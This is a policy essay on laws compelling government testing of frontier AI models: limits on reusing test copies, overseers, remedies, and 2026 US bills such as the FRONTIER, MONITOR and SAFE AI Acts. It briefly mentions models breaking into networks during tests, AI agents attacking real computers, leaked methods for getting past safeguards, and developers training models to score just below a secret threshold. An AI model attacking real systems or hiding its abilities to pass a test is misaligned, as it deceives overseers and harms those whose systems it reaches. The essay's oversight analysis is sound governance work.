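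Section 1 includes what testers "produce" to avoid the gap in the AI Act's deletion duty, which covers only "data collected".

Section 4 would change American practice by taking flaws found in compulsory tests out of the process the government uses to decide whether to report an unknown flaw or keep it for its own use. Under a policy the White House published in 2017, a group of agencies makes that decision, and the NSA provides the group's secretariat. Intelligence agencies would lose some useful flaws, but they could still look for others with models they had bought. The part about warnings follows the critical infrastructure law in the U.S. Code, which lets the government issue public warnings as long as it protects the source and the company's proprietary information.

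Deletion under section 5 is hard to prove, since an agency can't show that no other copy exists. The agency can make a hidden copy less likely by keeping the weights encrypted and storing the key in a tamper-resistant device. Destroying the key then also makes any encrypted backups useless. The developer should keep an unchanged copy of the weights so that officials can repeat the test if they get a new order. In the United States, Congress would also have to address federal records law, which generally bars agencies from destroying records without a schedule approved by the National Archives.

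### Three requests

A prosecutor is investigating whether a developer defrauded investors by telling them its model couldn't help hackers. The testing agency has just watched the model break into a defended network in 12 of 12 runs, and the prosecutor asks for the complete test file.

The agency has to refuse, because a fraud case is not one of the uses in section 2. It may tell the prosecutor that it suspects a crime, and the prosecutor can then demand the company's own evaluations and emails. Those would probably be better evidence, since fraud depends on what the executives knew. This follows the European Court of Justice's approach in *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), which Dow lost because the Commission had used material from earlier inspections only to open a new inquiry.

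The critical infrastructure law, by contrast, lets officials use information in any criminal case. If every test could produce criminal evidence, developers would have their lawyers control every conversation with testers, and test records might come out in open court. The stricter rule seems better for fraud, though many people would find it strange that a government couldn't prosecute a company with evidence it already had. A legislature could reasonably add an exception for crimes that put lives at risk.

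A military command believes that hackers have entered its supply network. It asks for a 60-day loan of the agency's copy of the model, which has its safeguards turned off. It wants to use the copy to search its own systems for flaws and "respond to the source".

The agency can't lend the command its copy of the model, even in an emergency. If the threat is specific and urgent, the agency's head can use section 6 to send the command technical details of how the model broke into similar networks. The written permission should limit the use of those details to repairing and defending the network, because "respond to the source" probably means hacking back. The command can also ask the developer for the model, as the NSA did with Mythos.

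If the developer refuses, the command must do without the model or find another legal power that covers its request. This is the hardest result of the clause to defend, because the attack is real and the copy is available. But the developer handed over the copy on the promise that officials would use it only for the test.

Britain's AI Security Institute, an allied testing body, wants to know whether the version of the model sold in Britain is also dangerous. It asks an American agency for its findings, its prompts and a login.

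The institute's purpose matches the original one, so the agency may send the findings once the institute has agreed in writing to the same limits. The agency may send the prompts only with the developer's consent and the agency head's approval. The institute should get a login directly from the developer, which can then limit the login to the British test and cancel it afterwards.

These limits are hard to enforce between Britain and the United States because no court could interpret the same rules for both. European competition authorities can share evidence fairly confidently because the EU's Court of Justice does this for them. If British intelligence obtained the report and used it for something else, the American agency could complain and stop sending reports, but it couldn't get the information back. The agency should therefore start with a short report that gives the result and the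 kind of task, and send the prompts only if the institute can't design its own equivalent test.

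## Judging a compelled-testing law: oversight, appeal and the US bills of 2026

A rule against reusing a test copy does little good unless someone outside the testing team can find out that officials have broken it and make them stop. Judges, auditors, legislators, the developer and the public can each do part of this, but they need different documents, and secrecy hinders them at different points.

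### What each overseer needs to see

A judge, or an independent officer with similar standing, should review a testing order before it takes effect. The request should state the question the tests are meant to answer, the level of access, what testers couldn't learn with less access, who will run the tests, and which orders the same developer has already received. Earlier orders matter because a series of them can amount to harassment even if each looks reasonable alone. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an independent officer called a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's interception warrant before it takes effect, except in urgent cases.

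This check weakens when the judge hears only the agency's side. Since 2015 the US surveillance court has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances, who can raise points the government might leave out. A testing law could let judges do the same when an order's purpose is too sensitive to show the developer.

In the United States, the natural auditor of a completed test is an inspector general, a department's internal watchdog. She needs the testers' logs, the list of people who received results, and the certificate of deletion. She should also be able to enter the laboratory and check which networks the model can reach. But her authority normally covers only her own department. If CAISI gave the NSA a copy of a model, the Commerce Department's inspector general could confirm the transfer but couldn't investigate what the NSA did with the copy, and the NSA's inspector general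 might not know what CAISI had promised the developer. A testing law should let the two investigate together.

Inspectors general also depend on the people they oversee. The defense secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must be notified. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is harder to dismiss, but intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO audits.

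Legislators mostly need to see patterns. They should know how many orders an agency issued, for what purposes and at what level of access, who else received the results, and how often someone broke the rules. A closed briefing can cover the secret parts, but a senator who learns there that an agency kept its test copy of a model can't tell her colleagues why she wants to change the law. An expiry date on the power helps because the agency must return to justify it, and a committee that has had no useful answers can refuse to renew it.

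The developer knows its model best and has the strongest reason to object. It can appeal against an order it can read, but not against something it never hears about, such as a new use of the government's own copy of the model. A right to sue over misuse is therefore worth little unless someone must tell the developer when an audit finds misuse, after a delay if necessary.

The public doesn't need the details of individual tests. US courts have published yearly counts of criminal wiretaps for decades while the wiretaps themselves stay secret, and a testing agency could do the same. But if only five companies build the most capable models, a line such as "one order in March, for biological risk" may identify the company to anyone who follows the news. The agency could avoid most of this problem by publishing yearly totals first and details of each order a year or two later.

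### The unpublished American framework

The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 was still unpublished in September, and CAISI had stopped publishing its research, so most of the overseers have little information. No judge approves the tests, because the framework compels nobody, and Executive Order 14409 gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. Inspectors general and congressional committees can ask for documents, but outsiders can't tell whether such requests are warranted. A participating developer presumably knows the terms it accepted and can withdraw if officials break them, though it might hesitate to do so after the export-control letter of June 2026.

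The secrecy covers the benchmark, the test results and the rules for officials, and the case for it differs in each.

The government has good reason to classify the benchmark. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could work out which attacks worry American defenders most. But someone outside the NSA should check where it has set the threshold, and a few experts with security clearances could do that without publishing anything.

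Test results are harder to publish. A full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals do the same, and a developer might volunteer less if every weakness became public before its launch. These risks justify editing and delaying reports, but not withholding them entirely. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models from the same companies, published its Zero Energy results. It also published a report on how agents it was responsible for attacked real computers, though that must have been embarrassing.

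CAISI may have stayed silent because writing for publication takes staff time and the centre has little money, not because it is concealing results. But an agency that publishes nothing can't answer critics who fear that it goes easy on the industry. CAISI did publish a harsh evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025. If an agency publishes the failures of foreign models but not American ones, its testing starts to look like trade policy. A law should require a short public summary of every test on the same timetable, whoever made the model.

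Secrecy about the rules for officials is the hardest to defend. Publishing a rule that forbids the NSA to keep a test copy would reveal nothing about any model or attack. Congress ought to know whether the framework's limits are weak before it makes the testing compulsory, and if they are strong, the government would gain by showing them to developers and allies. Some terms may concern one company's business and deserve protection, but officials could redact those.

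### Remedies that fit the breach

A court that finds an order too broad before testing starts can cancel or narrow it before any harm is done. Courts have fewer options later. If testers went looking for something outside the stated purpose, a judge can stop the government from relying on what they found, as the EU's Court of Justice did in Deutsche Bahn's case, but this doesn't help if officials wanted a hacking tool rather than evidence.

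Suppose a testing agency lends its copy of a model to a military command for 60 days. A judge can order the command to delete it, but the developer would struggle to prove any financial loss, since it has the same model and the same customers as before. If the law set a fixed sum for each day, the developer wouldn't have to prove a loss. One of the American drafts would charge a developer up to $1 million for each day that it breaks the rules. At the same rate, the agency would owe the developer up to $60 million for the loan. The law should take that money from the agency's own budget, because a general Treasury fund pays many court judgments against the United States, and losing a case may therefore have little effect on an agency's budget.

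Individual officials should also face a penalty for deliberate misuse. The penalty in the US statistical confidentiality law covers only disclosure, but this one should cover use as well. It should exempt anyone who followed written legal advice, because officials who fear punishment may share too little information, as the FBI did before September 2001.

Once a method for getting past a model's safeguards leaks, no remedy can make it secret again, so the agency should have to tell the developer within hours and pay for the repair.

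### Five bills and who would do the testing

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Five proposals deal most directly with testing. None is law, and any that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities in both houses, so the proposals are best read as drafts for the next Congress.

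| Proposal | Who would test | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | A developer that doesn't take part may not release its model |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | No power to block a particular model, though a court can order a company to comply |
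| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Private verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Private verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, December 2026) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

**The Hawley–Blumenthal bill**, sponsored by a Republican and a Democratic senator, is the most direct. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and supply what officials ask for, which may include code, training data and weights. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would attack the models with methods at least as advanced as those it expects criminals to use, and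 give each developer a formal report on the risks. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure buildings and scientists who can judge whether a model contains dangerous knowledge about weapons, but it also has many other uses for a capable model. The bill's penalty is also a concern. It is *no less than* $1 million a day, so a judge who thought a developer had refused in good faith couldn't reduce it below that. Unless a court suspended the penalty, a company that contested a demand for a month would pay at least $30 million. American courts require a chance to object before paying, so the bill would need to explicitly pause the penalty during a challenge.

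**The FRONTIER Act** has changed a good deal. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took the testing rules from their much longer Great American AI Act and introduced them as a separate bill with four colleagues on 23 July. That text, Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a yearly outside audit of whether a company followed its own safety plan if the company had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether the plan was good enough. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the July text would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure.

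Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three newest proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had already described the administration's recent actions as de facto licensing.

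A developer appeals a testing order to block it, but under a licensing law an official can do as much harm by failing to decide, since the model stays off the market until it is approved. A regulator could also use the delay to press for access that it couldn't otherwise justify. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline for the decision and a quick way to get a judge to enforce it.

**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grew. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises strong government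 oversight with due process, and emergency powers only for a "serious and immediate danger".

Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which they consider far too slow for AI. The delay could also leave the secretary with the bill's harshest power for a year and a half before many of the ordinary rules applied. The right to challenge an emergency order should begin on the same day as the power to issue one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants tough rules, also insists on a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing a model.

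Other proposals may shape the final law. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes AI safety principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

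### Nine questions for a bill

The debate in Washington has mostly been about who tests models and who can block a release. Hashim and colleagues compare the three newest bills on those points and on when the rules would take effect. Their comparison doesn't cover use restrictions, deletion or appeals, though the bills may well include provisions on them. Whether officials stay within their purpose depends on those provisions, so a reader has to look for them in the bills themselves.

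The table does this for the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). "Silent" means that the draft's sections on CAISI, transparency and auditors contain no such rule.

| Question | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Who tests? | Licensed auditors, every six months. CAISI also evaluates models, partly from "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" |
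| For what purpose? | Auditors: "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". CAISI: several aims, including "continued leadership in the United States" |
| With what access? | Auditors get "systems, and all other information reasonably necessary". The clause doesn't mention weights |
| Under what security? | Developers may impose "reasonable security protocols" on auditors. The draft sets no security level |
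| With what limit on use? | No government may use what a company shares with CAISI "to regulate an activity of such entity" |
| When must testers delete material? | Silent. Developers and auditors must keep audit records for "not less than 5 years" |
| Can the developer appeal against a demand? | Silent |
| What can a developer claim if officials misuse material? | Silent. A developer that breaks the rules can owe up to $1 million per violation per day |
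| When does the law expire? | After three years, including the limit on use |

#### A use restriction that blocks the wrong use

The draft restricts use, which puts it ahead of most laws on business secrets. But the restriction is almost the reverse of what a purpose limit should be. If a company tells CAISI that its model can break into hospital networks, no agency may use that information to regulate what the company is doing. The clause does not stop an intelligence agency from using it to break into a hospital network abroad, or a purchasing department from using it to negotiate a price.

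The drafters presumably wanted companies to talk freely to CAISI. A promise not to regulate is a sensible way to encourage volunteers to do that, but it fits badly with compulsory audits, which exist so that the government can act on them. CAISI may refer problems in audit reports to the attorney general for enforcement. But the ban covers the subsection that lists receiving those reports as a duty, so a company could argue that the government may not use its report against it. A court would probably try to preserve the enforcement power, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence.

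Another gap is that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The July FRONTIER Act has the same exception. Its purpose may simply be to keep military operations out of a safety law, but it also means that an auditor judging a company's plans needn't consider what could go wrong if an agency took a copy of the model and used it in a lawful attack.

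#### The protections that end too early

The draft's section on CAISI expires three years after it becomes law, and it contains both the secrecy rule and the limit on use. After that, neither would apply to the files CAISI still held. Trade secrets law would still restrict disclosure of those files, but it would barely restrict how they are used. The draft needs a clause that keeps both limits in force for as long as anyone holds the material, like the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

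#### Who would notice a breach

CAISI would have to send a yearly report to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee, covering its budget, its goals, foreign competition, staff shortages and new dangerous AI abilities. The report wouldn't have to include how often CAISI shared a company's information, or with whom. CAISI would also have to consult intelligence agencies about its evaluation methods and include some information about that coordination in the report. Legislators might learn more by asking, although neither committee supervises the NSA.

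*Congress moves at tech pace* notes a better idea in the July FRONTIER Act, a yearly GAO report on whether auditors are independent. A legislature could ask the GAO to examine the government's conduct in the same report.

The draft also protects whistleblowers, including contractors and former employees, who report violations of federal AI law. That would probably cover someone at a private audit firm who saw a colleague misuse a model. The protection applies to employers engaged in commerce, so a government tester would have to rely on the older laws for federal staff. Outsiders can't see much of what officials do with a copy of a model, so a colleague may be the only witness, and a testing law should expressly protect that colleague.

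The draft does not mention appeals, but a developer could still get some review. The attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty, and the developer can defend itself there. It could also challenge some of CAISI's decisions under general administrative law. But fines could build up daily while the developer waited for a ruling in the penalty case. A drafter could fix this by letting the developer take a disputed demand to a judge within, say, ten days, and pausing the penalty until the judge decides.

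### Private auditors or government testers

Most of these proposals would have private firms do the main testing. Supporters argue that government can't keep up with the technology. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The White House is taking the same approach without a law. Its AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues note.

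#### Independence

An auditor under the Great American AI Act draft would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, but the developer it audits would choose and pay it. There may be only about five customers in the country. An auditor with two of them as clients could lose half its audit income if it displeased one.

The licensing rules create the opposite incentive. CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. The July FRONTIER Act improved on this by sparing an auditor from revocation if it had found the problem and recommended a good fix, which rewards auditors for reporting problems. A legislature could do more by having the regulator assign auditors, with developers paying into a common fund.

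Freedman's accountability would come mostly from the licence, because the Great American AI Act draft protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps no insurer would cover the work and no firm would do it. But the draft's protection seems broad enough to apply even if the catastrophe began when thieves stole a model from a careless auditor.

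Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but a minister who wants a launch to succeed or fail can put pressure on them, as critics of CAISI feared. In its comment on a plan for private assessors, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology still thinks that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading laboratories. Creating an industry of auditors to examine five companies seems roundabout. The institute also warns that a testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its reported funding, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

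#### Leakage

The record so far doesn't favour either private evaluators or government bodies. Private evaluators were involved in the reported Mythos Preview breach and in the attacks by Claude models, but the British government's testers also let AI agents reach real computers, and the NSA lost its hacking tools.

Private auditing probably creates more places from which information can leak. If a firm audits two competitors, the same people may learn both companies' secrets. Under the Great American AI Act draft, audit reports would go to CAISI and any state attorney general who asked for them. That could mean 50 more offices, few of them used to protecting instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft should send the states only the findings. It usefully lets a developer limit what auditors see to protect its secrets, but requires the auditor to describe any important limit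 in its report.

#### Reuse

Private auditors have a clear advantage here because they do not break into foreign networks or supply an army. If an audit firm tests the model and reports only its conclusions, the government never holds the model. The firm could still misuse what it learns by selling advice to a competitor of the developer or training its own tools on the results, so a licence should forbid both.

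The advantage shrinks if the government can collect everything the auditor produced. Under the Great American AI Act draft, an auditor must give CAISI's director its full report and supporting material on request. For a hacking evaluation, that material could include working attacks. CAISI could then discuss these attacks with the intelligence agencies it has to consult. Each step would look like ordinary cooperation, as happens under China's rule on reporting software flaws. CAISI should be able to request attack code only when it needs the code to check a disputed finding.

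The SAFE AI Act's use of evaluators suggests another arrangement, in which government staff test models on the company's own computers. These staff don't depend on the company's fees, and no agency needs a copy of the model. But someone who spends years in a company's offices may come to share its view of what is safe, or start hoping for a job there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and generally moves them to another plant after seven years at most. AI evaluators should probably move much sooner, given how quickly the companies hire.

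Private auditors seem better suited to checking whether a company follows its own safety plan, since that mostly means reading records and interviewing staff. For tests of dangerous abilities, government evaluators working on the developer's premises seem better, if the law stops them from taking the model or its attacks back to their agency. The draft would also have to settle who employs these evaluators, because one on loan from the NSA would return there after her posting with everything she had learned.
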